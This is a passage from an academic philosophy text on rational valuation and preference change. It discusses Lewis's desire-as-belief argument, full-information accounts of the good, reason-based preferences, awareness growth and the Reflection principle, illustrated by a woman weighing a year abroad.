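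### Goodness and Lewis's argument

Someone who thinks that outcomes are good or bad whatever anyone wants can give a different answer. The woman's valuation was a belief about how good the year would be, and thinking improved it. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea a precise form in "Desire as Belief" (1988), in order to refute it. For any proposition A, let A\* be the proposition that A is good. The desire-as-belief thesis requires that a rational agent always have

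V(A) = P(A\*)

so that the desirability of A for her equals her credence that A is good. (Her desirabilities must then lie between 0 and 1.) If the thesis were true, every change in a rational agent's valuations would be a change in her beliefs about goodness.

Lewis thought he was arguing against the opponents of Hume, who hold that some beliefs require a corresponding desire. Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), point out that A\* could equally mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires, and that many people who doubt that anything is objectively good would accept the thesis on that reading. A successful argument against the thesis would therefore also count against the idea that a valuation is a belief about what one would want on reflection.

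The simplest version of Lewis's argument comes from a second paper, from 1996. It adds the assumption, called Invariance, that the desirability of A stays the same when the agent learns that A is true. This looks reasonable because Jeffrey's formula already calculates V(A) on the supposition that A is true.

Before she learns A, the thesis sets V(A) equal to P(A\*). When she learns A, her credence in A\* becomes P(A\* given A), and the thesis now sets the desirability of A equal to that. By Invariance the two desirabilities are the same, so

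P(A\*) = P(A\* given A)

A and A\* must be independent, and must stay independent whatever she learns, because the thesis is supposed to hold at all times. But ordinary learning can make them dependent.

Let A be the proposition that the woman goes abroad. Suppose that A and A\* each have a credence of 1/2 and are independent.

| | A\* true | A\* false |
|---|---|---|
| A true | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A false | 1/4 | 1/4 |

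Her credence in A\* is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 given A. A friend she trusts completely then tells her that at least one of A and A\* is true. She rules out the bottom right cell and gives each of the others 1/3. Her credence in A\* is now 2/3, but her credence in A\* given A is still (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. The thesis implies that going has a desirability of 2/3. If she then learns that she will go, the thesis implies that its desirability falls to 1/2, which violates Invariance.

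The argument doesn't depend on the friend's news, which is contrived. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe a more general way to produce the conflict by moving credence within the bottom row. If 1/10 moves from the right cell to the left, her credence in A\* rises to 0.6 while her credence in A\* given A stays at 0.5. Requiring only that desirability be close or proportional to the credence in goodness doesn't help, because shifts like this can make the two differ widely in either direction. Lewis concluded that we must reject either the thesis or the standard theory of rational belief and desire, and he rejected the thesis.

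### Replies to Lewis

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes a single proposition A\* for each A, the same for every agent in every state of mind. The word "here" refers to different places depending on who uses it and when. If "good" similarly depends on the credences and desires of the person thinking, then "going is good" may express one proposition before the friend speaks and another afterwards. The proof does not rule out that the new proposition has the same credence with and without A.

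Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. If going has a desirability of 1/2, the woman probably has a credence of 1/2 in something, such as that a certain coin will land heads, and we could always call that proposition A\*, even though it has nothing to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established ethical theories supply a suitable proposition for independent reasons. On the view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls a thing good is reporting that she approves of it. Similarly, on some theories the right act for a person is the one that maximises expected goodness by her own credences, so what is right for her depends on them.

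The reply preserves a link between desire and belief, but it makes mistakes harder to find. If "going is good" means that the woman approves of going at the time she says it, she may have been right to say it in the morning and right to deny it at night. Lewis had objected that a similar theory of "if" sentences left no room for people to disagree or change their minds. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them formed the attitude badly. The same could be true of one person at two times. But then there must be better and worse ways to form an attitude, and the woman's mistake in the morning would be that she formed her approval badly, since her belief that she approved was true.

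Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance instead. On the usual reading of Jeffrey's theory, empty news is always worth 0. As in the example of the picnicker and the rain, this value must equal the average of V(A) and V(not A), weighted by the agent's credences. As she becomes certain of A, almost all the weight falls on V(A), so V(A) has to approach 0. Jeffrey accepted that nobody can desire what she already believes to be true, and Socrates makes a similar claim in Plato's *Symposium*.

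In the earlier calculation, going was worth 4 and staying was worth 3. We subtract their average from each so that the empty news has value 0.

| Credence that she will go | Average of going and staying | Going, with empty news at 0 | Staying, with empty news at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.99 | 3.99 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

The desirability of going falls almost to zero, but it is still exactly 1 higher than the desirability of staying. Bradley and Stefánsson attribute changes of this kind to how the theory assigns numbers, not to a change in which outcomes are better than others.

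On the original scale, going is worth 4 both before and after she learns that she will go, because V(A) depends only on her credences given A and the values of the detailed possibilities within A, and learning A changes neither. Invariance therefore fails if we reset the zero whenever she learns something, but holds if we keep the values of fully detailed possibilities fixed. Bradley and Stefánsson set the second option aside as a non-standard reading of Jeffrey's theory, but Lewis's argument still works for a critic who adopts it.

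Lewis also argued that his opponents must keep those values fixed, because a possibility described in every relevant respect includes the truth about what is good. Someone who changes her mind about what is good should therefore find the possibility more or less credible, but no better or worse. His example was the possibility that pain is the only good thing and that everyone is about to suffer terribly for ever. He said he had to value this possibility highly, although he gave it almost no credence.

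Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that believers in goodness need not accept such self-referring propositions. Bradley and the philosopher Christian List had already built a framework without these propositions in 2009. Each possibility in the framework pairs a complete set of ordinary facts with a complete set of facts about how good those ordinary facts are. The framework contains the proposition that it would be good if she went, but not the proposition that it would be good if it were good that she went. One can state the desire-as-belief thesis in this framework without having to accept Invariance.

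They nevertheless reject the simple form of the thesis because of an example in which two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and may drown. Someone on board is almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and finds saving both about twice as desirable as saving only Ann. The thesis then requires her credence that saving both would be good to be close to 2, but credence cannot exceed 1. To avoid this, her credence that saving Ann would be good could be at most about 1/2, or about 1/6 if six friends had fallen in. The problem arises because the thesis treats goodness as all or nothing, although desires vary in strength.

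The philosopher John Broome proposed a version with degrees in 1991. Let G₁, G₂, ... be the propositions that the world is good to degree g₁, g₂, ... Then

V(A) = g₁ · P(G₁ given A) + g₂ · P(G₂ given A) + ...

If we read the 10 and −5 in the woman's earlier calculation as degrees of goodness, going is again worth 4. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's once we sort possible worlds into levels by their desirability. But if V(A) moves towards 0 when she learns A, the right side of Broome's formula must change too, even though all her credences given A stay the same. They conclude that the levels must shift. As going becomes more neutral for her, the worlds in which she goes move to a different level, so "the world is good to degree 4" is no longer true in the same worlds. Like Hájek and Pettit, they end up with a shifting notion of goodness, but they deny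 that Lewis's argument was sound.

If the levels merely record the woman's own desirabilities, then her expectation of goodness is the same as her valuation, and it cannot be evidence that the valuation is right. Bradley and Stefánsson also allow for an objective ordering of worlds from worse to better, which her desirabilities would be meant to match. She could then misplace the year abroad in that ordering, and thinking could help her place it better. Lewis's argument doesn't rule this out, but none of the replies gives a reason to believe that such an ordering exists. The fact that there are propositions about goodness to believe doesn't show that it exists, because, as Bradley and Stefánsson note, all of them might be false or indeterminate.

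### What the agent would want after full reflection

Even if nothing is objectively good, there might be a fact about what is good for a particular person, which depends on what she would want if she knew and understood enough. Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this view in "Moral Realism" (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete knowledge of his own body, mind and surroundings and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's view clear liquids are what is good for Lonnie.

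The test is what a better informed version of a person would want for the actual person, rather than for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a guidebook, since he already knows everything in it, but he may want Lonnie to have one. On this test, the woman's valuation of 4 for the year abroad would be an estimate of how much her fully informed self would want her to go. An evening's thought could make that estimate more accurate.

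The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why a subjectivist should prefer informed desires to uninformed ones. We want a watch to have a good battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and we would lose this reason to check the battery. Likewise, if a person's own attitudes make things good for her, it is unclear why the attitudes she would have with more information should count for more. Lonnie's case has an easy answer, because he wants to feel better and is wrong about what milk would do. But that answer depends on the further consequences of drinking milk. It is not available where the advisor and the person advised agree about all the consequences and still want different things, which is where Railton's theory adds something new.

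In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One problem is that how people value things depends partly on limits that a fully informed self would not have. For example, if someone has only ever known life in a small farming community, part of what her life is like for her comes from not having alternatives in mind. An advisor who vividly remembers a hundred other lives cannot also have that experience, and if she forgets them in order to have it, she can no longer compare the lives.

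*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) raises a related difficulty. Rosati considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in business and a life in the arts. Each choice would make us a different person, with different loves and hates, and she asks how we could compare the pleasures and pains we would have as these different people. The woman who goes abroad may come to value independence, and the woman who stays may come to value being close to her family. An advisor could not learn from full information about both lives which of these two people should do the comparing.

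Rosati also doubts that the advisor's verdict would have any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argues that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and that becoming fully informed might change someone so much that the resulting advisor no longer speaks for her. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reports Rosati's further objection that the theory identifies a person with her present motives, even though her ideals about what kind of person to be may conflict with them. He replies that these ideals are among her motives, so an advisor who started from all of her motives would take them into account. This answers the objection but leaves open how the advisor should settle a conflict between an ideal and the other motives.

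### When the order of reflection matters

Suppose two relatives want to talk to the woman before she decides. Her aunt, who emigrated at twenty, argues for making a life of one's own. Her brother argues for staying near the people who rely on one. Each is persuasive to someone the other has not already won over. People who have listened to the aunt tend to hear talk of duty as an excuse for fear, while people who have listened to the brother tend to hear talk of self-discovery as an excuse for vanity. The woman ends up valuing going at 8 if the aunt speaks first and at 1 if the brother does. She values staying at 3 in both cases. She hears the same arguments in either order and makes no mistake of fact or logic.

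Her present valuation of 4 is 4 too low by the first endpoint and 3 too high by the second. If what is good for her is whatever she would want after full reflection, and both endpoints count as full reflection, then there is no single number that her valuation could be an estimate of, and a valuation of 5 would be no more accurate than 4.

Order can affect ordinary beliefs too, but this is less of a problem. A juror may be swayed by whichever lawyer speaks first, but whether the defendant took the money does not depend on that order, so one of the two possible verdicts is wrong. A juror who updated perfectly would not be swayed in this way. If she learns two facts for certain and conditionalises on both, she reaches the same credences in either order, because either way she ends up with her old credences conditional on both facts. The woman's advisor could follow this rule perfectly and still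 be affected by the order, since the rule governs her credences and not what she comes to care about.

A railway timetable may well help to predict what the woman will want, but it should not decide what is good for her. It would do so if her valuation were treated as a forecast of where she will end up. If each relative is equally likely to speak first, the forecast is 1/2 × 8 + 1/2 × 1 = 4.5, although she will end up at either 8 or 1. If the aunt's train is running late, the aunt is less likely to speak first, and the forecast drops towards 1.

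The theorist could instead specify the right order, or the right kind of reflection, but would then have to say what makes it right. If the woman's present attitudes determine this, they may be as divided about how to reflect as they are about going abroad, and the theory would provide no way to correct them. If her fully reflective attitudes determine it, the definition is circular and still does not pick out one endpoint, because she may end up equally glad of whichever order she followed. If she heard the aunt first, for example, she may be glad because it taught her to see through her brother.

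The same problem arises over which experiences to include in full reflection. Imagine a religious retreat where almost every visitor ends up wanting to stay for good. For a woman considering a visit, full knowledge of the ways she might live seems to require knowing what the retreat is like from the inside. Before going, she would say that it would cloud her judgement, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. If there were an independent fact about how good such a life is, we could ask which of these views fits it. On Railton's kind of theory, we have to decide whether full reflection includes the retreat before we can say what is good for her.

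If careful reflection led a person to the same valuation by almost any route, these worries would be mostly hypothetical, and the endpoint would be a fact she could estimate. No general argument shows that it does, and the answer probably varies from one question to another. Different routes may also lead to endpoints that match on only some comparisons. Suppose the woman is considering a third option, a job in sales that she would value at −5 whichever relative spoke first. She would rank going abroad above this job at both endpoints, so if she now prefers the job, she is mistaken by the standard of full reflection. But whether she would rank going above staying depends on which relative spoke first, so changing her mind about that comparison brings her no closer to any fact.

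### The desires the agent already has

A more modest standard compares a valuation with the agent's current basic desires. As in Hume, those desires can't themselves be corrected, but two kinds of mistake are still possible. The woman may add up her existing wants wrongly, as when her quick guess of 10 for a sociable year turned out to be 8. Or she may be wrong about what she wants. She thinks she wants to go for the sake of the language, but when she imagines a year in which she learns it and nobody at home ever hears about it, the year no longer appeals to her. Her real reason was to impress people. She had that desire before she recognised it, so she has corrected a belief about herself.

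Calling her valuation mistaken in either way assumes that she has basic desires it should reflect. In 2008 the economist Ken Binmore defended a strict version of this assumption, which requires preferences, beliefs and judgements about what is feasible to be independent of one another. He named it after Aesop, whose fox decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour. On this view, a preference is intrinsic only if nothing the agent could learn would change it.

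Richard Bradley replies in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) that he doubts people have any preferences of this kind. Most people want to be wealthy, attractive and healthy, but not if their good fortune would make others envious enough to kill them. Even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs, since someone who learned that the chocolate had gone off would choose the strawberry.

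These examples count against Binmore's definition but not against the one used here, which calls a preference fundamental if it does not derive from another preference. Such a preference can still change when the agent learns something. For example, a colleague's death may turn a man against money without teaching him anything about what money can do. So even if information could change any preference, it would not follow that every preference derives from others.

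There is a regress argument for the existence of fundamental preferences in this weaker sense. The woman may want to learn the language so that she can read its novels, and want to read them because she enjoys them. Her reasons must end, go on for ever or form a circle. They cannot go on for ever if each preference is a separate state of a finite mind. If they formed a circle, she would want to read the novels only in order to learn the language she wants to read them in, which would explain neither preference. So some preferences, probably including many simple tastes, rest on no others.

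The step about circles is weak because preferences might support one another as the answers in a crossword do, with none coming first. There would then be no bottom layer, so we could not test whether a change of valuation was a correction by checking whether that layer stayed the same. We could still ask what started the change. Bradley distinguishes changes that begin with a new belief from changes that begin with a new desire, and this distinction makes sense whether or not preferences have a bottom layer.

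Binmore's side could also answer Bradley by describing the options more fully. They could specify that both ice creams are fresh and that nobody will be envious, and keep adding details until nothing relevant is left to learn. A preference between options described so completely would be immune to information. Lewis similarly argued that the value of a fully described possibility cannot depend on anyone's beliefs, and Bradley opposed that argument too. On this view immune preferences are possible in principle, but people rarely have preferences between options described in such detail. If the woman has never formed an attitude to twenty Sundays alone in a rented flat, her existing desires may not settle how bad they would be. In that case, her valuation of the year cannot be right or wrong on that point.

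## When thinking brings new considerations to mind

While thinking about the year abroad one evening, the woman remembers that her father is ill. She has known this for months, and she knows how long the flight home takes, but until now she had weighed only the adventure against the company of her old friends. With her father in mind, she prefers to stay. She hasn't learned a new fact or corrected a miscalculation, and it would be odd to say that she loves her father more than she did that morning.

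### Preferences built from reasons

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, offer a model of this kind of change. It starts from the properties of the options, such as being cheap or being far from home. At any time only some properties move the agent, and the set of these is her motivational state. She also has a weighing relation, which is a ranking of bundles of properties. If M is her motivational state, then

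she ranks x at least as high as y exactly when {properties in M that x has} ranks at least as high as {properties in M that y has}

One of their examples is a choice between cakes. The agent ranks the bundle of properties "sweet and healthy" first, "healthy" second, "sweet" third and the empty bundle last. When both properties motivate her, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet cake that isn't healthy. When only sweetness motivates her, the healthy cake counts as the empty bundle, so she prefers the sweet one. The same ranking produces both preferences.

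Suppose the woman ranks "adventure" above "old friends", and "old friends" above "adventure, far from an ailing parent".

| Properties that motivate her | Going | Staying | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| adventure, old friends | adventure | old friends | go |
| adventure, old friends, far from an ailing parent | adventure, far from an ailing parent | old friends | stay |

Her beliefs and her ranking of bundles are the same in both rows. Only the set of properties that motivate her has grown. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) call these properties the agent's motivating reasons.

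The model rules out some changes of mind. Dietrich and List prove that a single ranking of bundles underlies an agent's preferences if those preferences meet two conditions. She must be indifferent between options with the same motivating properties, and her preference between two options must not change when she starts to consider a property that neither has. The proof also assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate her, so could the set of properties they share. If the woman remembers that the job in sales comes with a car, she may rank that job higher. But if remembering the car made her prefer staying to going, neither of which comes with a car, no fixed ranking of bundles could explain the change. Considering a property that both options share, however, can change her preference between them. She may notice that she would be short of money whether she went or stayed,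 and find that old friends now matter more to her than adventure.

### Whether the preference has really changed

The woman's ranking of bundles stayed the same all evening, so one could say that her preferences never changed. One can defend this description in two ways.

The first is to treat her change of mind as a response to information. Going abroad is then a gamble over more detailed outcomes, and she revises her credences in those outcomes but not her preferences among them. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, develop a model of this type. In their main example, a diner wants to eat some sushi until he learns that the fish is old. Throughout, he prefers eating fresh sushi to not eating, and not eating to eating stale sushi. To decide whether he wants to eat, he compares the most plausible situation in which he eats with the most plausible one in which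 he doesn't. He no longer wants the sushi after the news because the most plausible meal has changed from fresh to stale.

This does not fit the woman, because she was already certain that her father was ill. In the model, if someone learns something she already took for granted and her view of what is plausible stays the same, her preferences do not change. Dietrich and List add that conditionalisation only ever rules possibilities out, so it cannot easily explain a preference that goes back and forth. The woman might forget about her father during a busy week and want to go again. They also describe an alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he expects the wine to tempt him once he is inside. If his preferences could change only in response to information, he would not need to protect himself like this.

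The second defence is more promising. On this defence, her real preferences are over the options as she sees them. "A year of adventure" and "a year of adventure far from a sick father" are then different options, and she always preferred staying to the second. The mathematics is the same on either description, and Dietrich and List suggest that we may have to turn to psychology to choose between them. Lang and van der Torre note that whether the diner's preferences change may also depend on the language we use. His ranking of situations stays the same if the language can express whether the fish is fresh, but changes if it can express only whether he eats.

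But a fixed ranking of bundles is weak evidence that someone still wants the same things. The man who stopped caring about money also fits the model, since we can say that "well paid" has dropped out of the properties that motivate him. Dietrich and List mention a person who, after suffering from gallstones, chooses food for its healthiness and no longer cares whether it tastes rich. If the model covers these cases as easily as the case of the remembered parent, it cannot by itself distinguish a change in what people care about from a change in what they have in mind.

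To separate them, we need to know what makes a property motivate someone. Dietrich and List leave this open, allowing that it could be attention, awareness, understanding or emotional response. For the woman it was attention, since anyone could have changed her mind that morning by mentioning her father. The alcoholic can describe the taste of wine well from outside the bar, but it doesn't tempt him until he goes in. The woman's new preference therefore matches the answer she would have given all along if asked to weigh all the considerations, which is a good reason to call it a correction. The alcoholic's preference inside the bar conflicts with the answer he gave outside with the same facts in mind.

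In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz points out that a preference reveals little about the reasons for it. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only property that motivates her predicts the same choice. We could count a property as motivating only if it is the agent's reason, but Schwarz notes that it is then unclear what attention has to do with motivation. So the woman's reversal alone does not establish that her father was what she had overlooked. We would also need her account of the evening, or evidence that a reminder has the same effect.

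Schwarz also notes that some reasons, such as rain as a reason to carry an umbrella, matter only because of something else a person wants. The distance from her father may be one of these. If she wants to be at his bedside if he gets worse, then she had overlooked a likely consequence of going, and she completed her forecast during her evening of thought. If she instead thinks it wrong in itself to leave a sick parent, then she had failed to apply a standard she already held.

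### Possibilities the agent had never considered

The woman at least knew about her father. When Columbus set out for India, he could not have given any credence to finding a continent he had never imagined. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, use his voyage as an example of growing awareness, in which an agent's list of possibilities gets longer. In ordinary learning, she deletes possibilities and scales up her credences in the rest. Karni and Vierø's agent does the opposite. She makes room for the new possibilities by scaling down the old ones in proportion, so that for any old states s and t to which she gave some credence,

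new P(s) / new P(t) = old P(s) / old P(t)

A state in their theory specifies what consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences make 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. The ratios then hold between the pairs that replace the old states. The theory also assumes that the agent ranks gambles over the old consequences as before, so the utilities of those consequences stay the same.

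In Savage's table, the woman gave a friendly town a credence of 0.6 and an unfriendly one 0.4, and going was worth 4. It now occurs to her for the first time that her employer might close the foreign office and send her home within weeks, an outcome she values at −1. If she gives this a credence of 0.3, the other credences drop to 0.42 and 0.28, which are still in the ratio of 3 to 2. Going is then worth 0.42 × 10 + 0.28 × (−5) + 0.3 × (−1) = 2.5, and she prefers to stay. In general, a credence of x in the closure makes going worth

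(1 − x) × 4 + x × (−1) = 4 − 5x

so she prefers to stay whenever x is above 0.2.

Her first valuation was mistaken because it was partly a forecast of the year, and the forecast left something out. But the theory does not determine x, so she could value going at almost anything between 4 and −1 without breaking its rules. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting credences either. That is true, but it means we can seldom use the theory to show that a particular new valuation is wrong. In later work, Karni and Vierø (2016) model agents who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who attach both a likelihood and a utility to such discoveries. Such an agent would have allowed for some unpleasant surprise in her original 4.

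Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rational people must always keep the old ratios. In one of their examples, a man's partner tells him she has to work late, and then he sees her go into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. If his odds on an affair over mere friendship were 9 to 1, under the rule he should keep them there. But a party would explain what he saw without any affair, so he should lower them.

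In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a new consideration splits old possibilities without adding to them. A filmgoer with poor French and German wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to her that the dialogue may be easy or hard to follow. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose easy dialogue, which she associates with thrillers, so she now thinks a thriller more likely. One could object that she should have worked this out already and is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson grant that she had most of what she needed, but reply that she could not have made the inference before she thought of the dialogue's difficulty.

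A defender of the rule could also divide such changes into two steps, so that the ratios stay the same when the new idea arrives and the agent revises them afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing would prompt the second step. In their view, a new idea can change how an agent understands the relations among her old ones, so there is no general way to pick out the credences that it should leave alone. A new consideration can therefore lower the value of going for the woman even if it adds no new outcome. If it strikes her that her colleagues may speak only the local language at lunch, her odds on a friendly town may drop from 3:2 to even, which makes going worth 2.5.

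Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that the old credences cannot settle the matter. She compares two cases. In the first, a guest hears singing in the shower and thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant he knows of. Then it occurs to him that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone about to see a fair coin tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion. He then becomes aware that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Suppose the new possibility gets a credence of 0.2 in each case.

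| | Singer in the shower | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Before | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
| After, with the old ratio kept | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 | heads 0.4, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| After, sensibly | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 | heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

Keeping the ratio is reasonable for the singer but absurd for the coin. It would lower the value of a ticket that pays 100 on heads from 50 to 40, even though the design on the tails side has no effect on how the coin lands. Steele and Stefánsson propose keeping the ratio of two old possibilities only when the new one is not evidence for either over the other. They did not design this restriction for mixed cases like these, and it gives the same answer for the singer and the coin.

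Since the old credences match, Mahtani thinks the difference must come from attitudes the person already had to the possibility he had not consciously considered. She supports this with an example. A first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be only mildly surprised to hear of another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed in the flat would be astonished, though the idea had not occurred to either of them. She argues that we could not explain this difference if neither had any prior attitude to the possibility.

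This is plausible but not conclusive, since both people could have formed an opinion on the spot from other things they knew about the flat. If the attitude already existed, becoming aware of the possibility brought the person's valuations into line with it, much as mentioning the woman's father would have done for her. If it didn't, the person worked out something new from old information, as in a calculation. In either case, the person's beliefs changed, not their tastes.

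### Changes in how one thing bears on another

Thinking can also change how strongly one possibility bears on another without introducing a new possibility. In Jeffrey's version of the year-abroad case, the value of going dropped from 4 to 2.5 when the woman's credence that she would be lonely if she went rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Suppose she makes this change after picturing the winter. Her confidence that she will go doesn't change, and her credence that she would be lonely at home stays at 0.1.

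Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence gives a bad result here if we apply it to loneliness. Suppose her credence that she will go is 0.5. Her overall credence in a lonely year is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. If we use the rule to raise this to 0.3, her credence that she will go rises to 0.52 and her credence that she would be lonely at home rises to 0.125, though nothing she thought about that evening supports either change.

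*Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* (Bradley 2005) gives a separate rule for changes in conditional belief and applies it to preferences. The woman keeps her credence in going at 0.5 and shifts credence only between the two ways going could turn out.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Go and be lonely | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Go and not be lonely | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Stay and be lonely | 0.05 | 0.05 |
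| Stay and not be lonely | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Bradley also argues that a change like this can be basic, meaning it need not follow from any fact the agent has learned. Someone who prefers Garber's approach could insist that the woman did learn a fact: that what she knows about the winter makes loneliness likely. But Garber's method requires her to have had a prior credence in that claim, and she may never have had one.

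If Bradley is right, the fact that she learned nothing does not show that her tastes changed. We also cannot infer that they stayed the same, since coming to dislike loneliness more could have made her prefer to stay. Bradley's rule can help her adjust her other attitudes to fit a change, but it gives her no reason to make that change. He regards such rules as tools in an art of judgement, not as valid rules of inference.

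### Experiences that teach and experiences that alter

Mahtani does not try to extend her account to radically new concepts or to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as when she first tastes durian, a pungent tropical fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. Having a child may transform someone in both ways.

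The diner who tried turmeric for the first time learned what it tastes like. She may already have been disposed to like that taste. The soup changed her tastes only if she would not have liked turmeric before, and nothing in the story suggests this.

Paul argues that people cannot make some major decisions in the usual way, by estimating how good each outcome would be for them, because they don't know what the outcomes are like. On this view, if the woman has never lived alone, she cannot arrive at a value of −5 for a lonely year by thinking harder. A critic could reply that she can ask people who have lived alone and treat her own reaction as one more uncertainty. If she thinks it equally likely that she would hate the solitude (−10) or hardly mind it (0), the average is −5. This reply works better for experiences that teach her something than for those that change her values. In the second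 case she faces the problem that Rosati raised, because she cannot learn from other people's reports whether to judge the year by her present values or by the ones she would acquire.

An evening of vividly imagining the Sundays is itself an experience. It may have taught the woman how much she already minded being alone, or it may have given her a dread of being alone that she did not have before. In the first case, she would have minded the Sundays just as much if she had gone abroad without picturing them. In the second, she would have minded them less.

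## Tests based on what the agent expects to conclude

After the evening, the woman may be unable to tell whether it taught her something about herself or changed her. Before she starts, she can ask two easier questions: what she expects to conclude, and whether she would trust that conclusion. Philosophers have turned both questions into exact conditions, first on belief and then on desire.

### Reflection for belief

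Bas van Fraassen proposed in "Belief and the Will" (1984) that a rational person treats her later self as an expert. For any proposition A and number r, his principle, called Reflection, requires that

P(A given that later P(A) = r) = r

where P is her present credence. If she obeys it, her present credence equals the average of the later credences she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The ticket's owner obeys it before she computes the digit of pi. She expects to end up with a credence of 1 in a 7 (with probability 1/10) or a credence of 0 (with probability 9/10), and the average is the 1/10 she has now.

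Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes van Fraassen's argument for Reflection, which uses a Dutch book with bets made at different times. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, lists the bets, which the year abroad can illustrate. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.6 that the town will be friendly. She thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she will wake up tomorrow in a cheerful mood with a credence of 0.8, and she doesn't regard the mood as evidence about the town. Her present credence is therefore still 0.6 on the supposition that tomorrow's will be 0.8, which violates Reflection.

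A bookmaker now offers her two bets, and she considers both fair. In the first, he pays her 60 for a ticket that will pay him 100 if the town is friendly, but they cancel the sale unless her credence tomorrow is 0.8. In the second, he bets her 10, at even odds, that her credence tomorrow won't be 0.8. If she wakes up with a credence of 0.8, he sells the ticket back to her for 80, a price she will then consider fair.

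| Bookmaker's gain | Her credence tomorrow is 0.8 | Her credence tomorrow is not 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | buys at 60, sells at 80: 20 | sale cancelled: 0 |
| Side bet | −10 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

He makes 10 in either case, without knowing anything about the town or her mood that she doesn't know herself.

Yet her refusal to trust the mood seems sensible, and Briggs collects harder cases. Someone is about to take a drug that will make her 99 percent sure she can fly by flapping her arms. By Reflection, she should already be 99 percent sure of it. Someone eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. By Reflection, she should now have a credence of 0.1 that there is spaghetti on her plate. Many of van Fraassen's critics used stories like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens would derange him. Van Fraassen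 (1995) replied with a new argument that does not rely on Dutch books.

Critics of the principle had to explain what was wrong with the betting argument for it. David Christensen argued that a person's credences at different times need not fit together, any more than those of two different people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences without some coherence between her earlier and later selves. Briggs argues instead that the bets reveal "self-doubt" rather than incoherence. The woman loses money because she expects to pay too much for the ticket tomorrow, and it is not a mistake to expect to make one. Briggs therefore restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalise on true evidence. The restricted principle follows from the rules of probability, given a few idealising assumptions.

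One of those assumptions is that the agent knows her own credences. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine what happens without it. Suppose someone now has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. She will learn the result if it lands heads, but will keep her credence of 0.5 in heads if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than her present credence. If the coin lands tails, she ought to notice that she isn't certain of heads and conclude that it landed tails. She can stay at 0.5 only if she is unsure what her own credence is. Zollman and Dorst find that if she reliably acts on her credences, she either corrects herself or loses money in two of their three versions of the betting story. They also hold that a loss counts against an agent only if she could have foreseen it, so the bookmaker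 must not have more evidence or computing power than she does. Hacking's reply to Savage relied on a similar idea.

### Beliefs that change through thought

An agent who only thinks further receives no new evidence, so Briggs's restricted principle does not obviously apply to her. In *Radical Probabilism*, Abram Demski argues that a form of Reflection still does. The title is Jeffrey's name for his view that conditionalisation is one of many rational ways to change one's mind.

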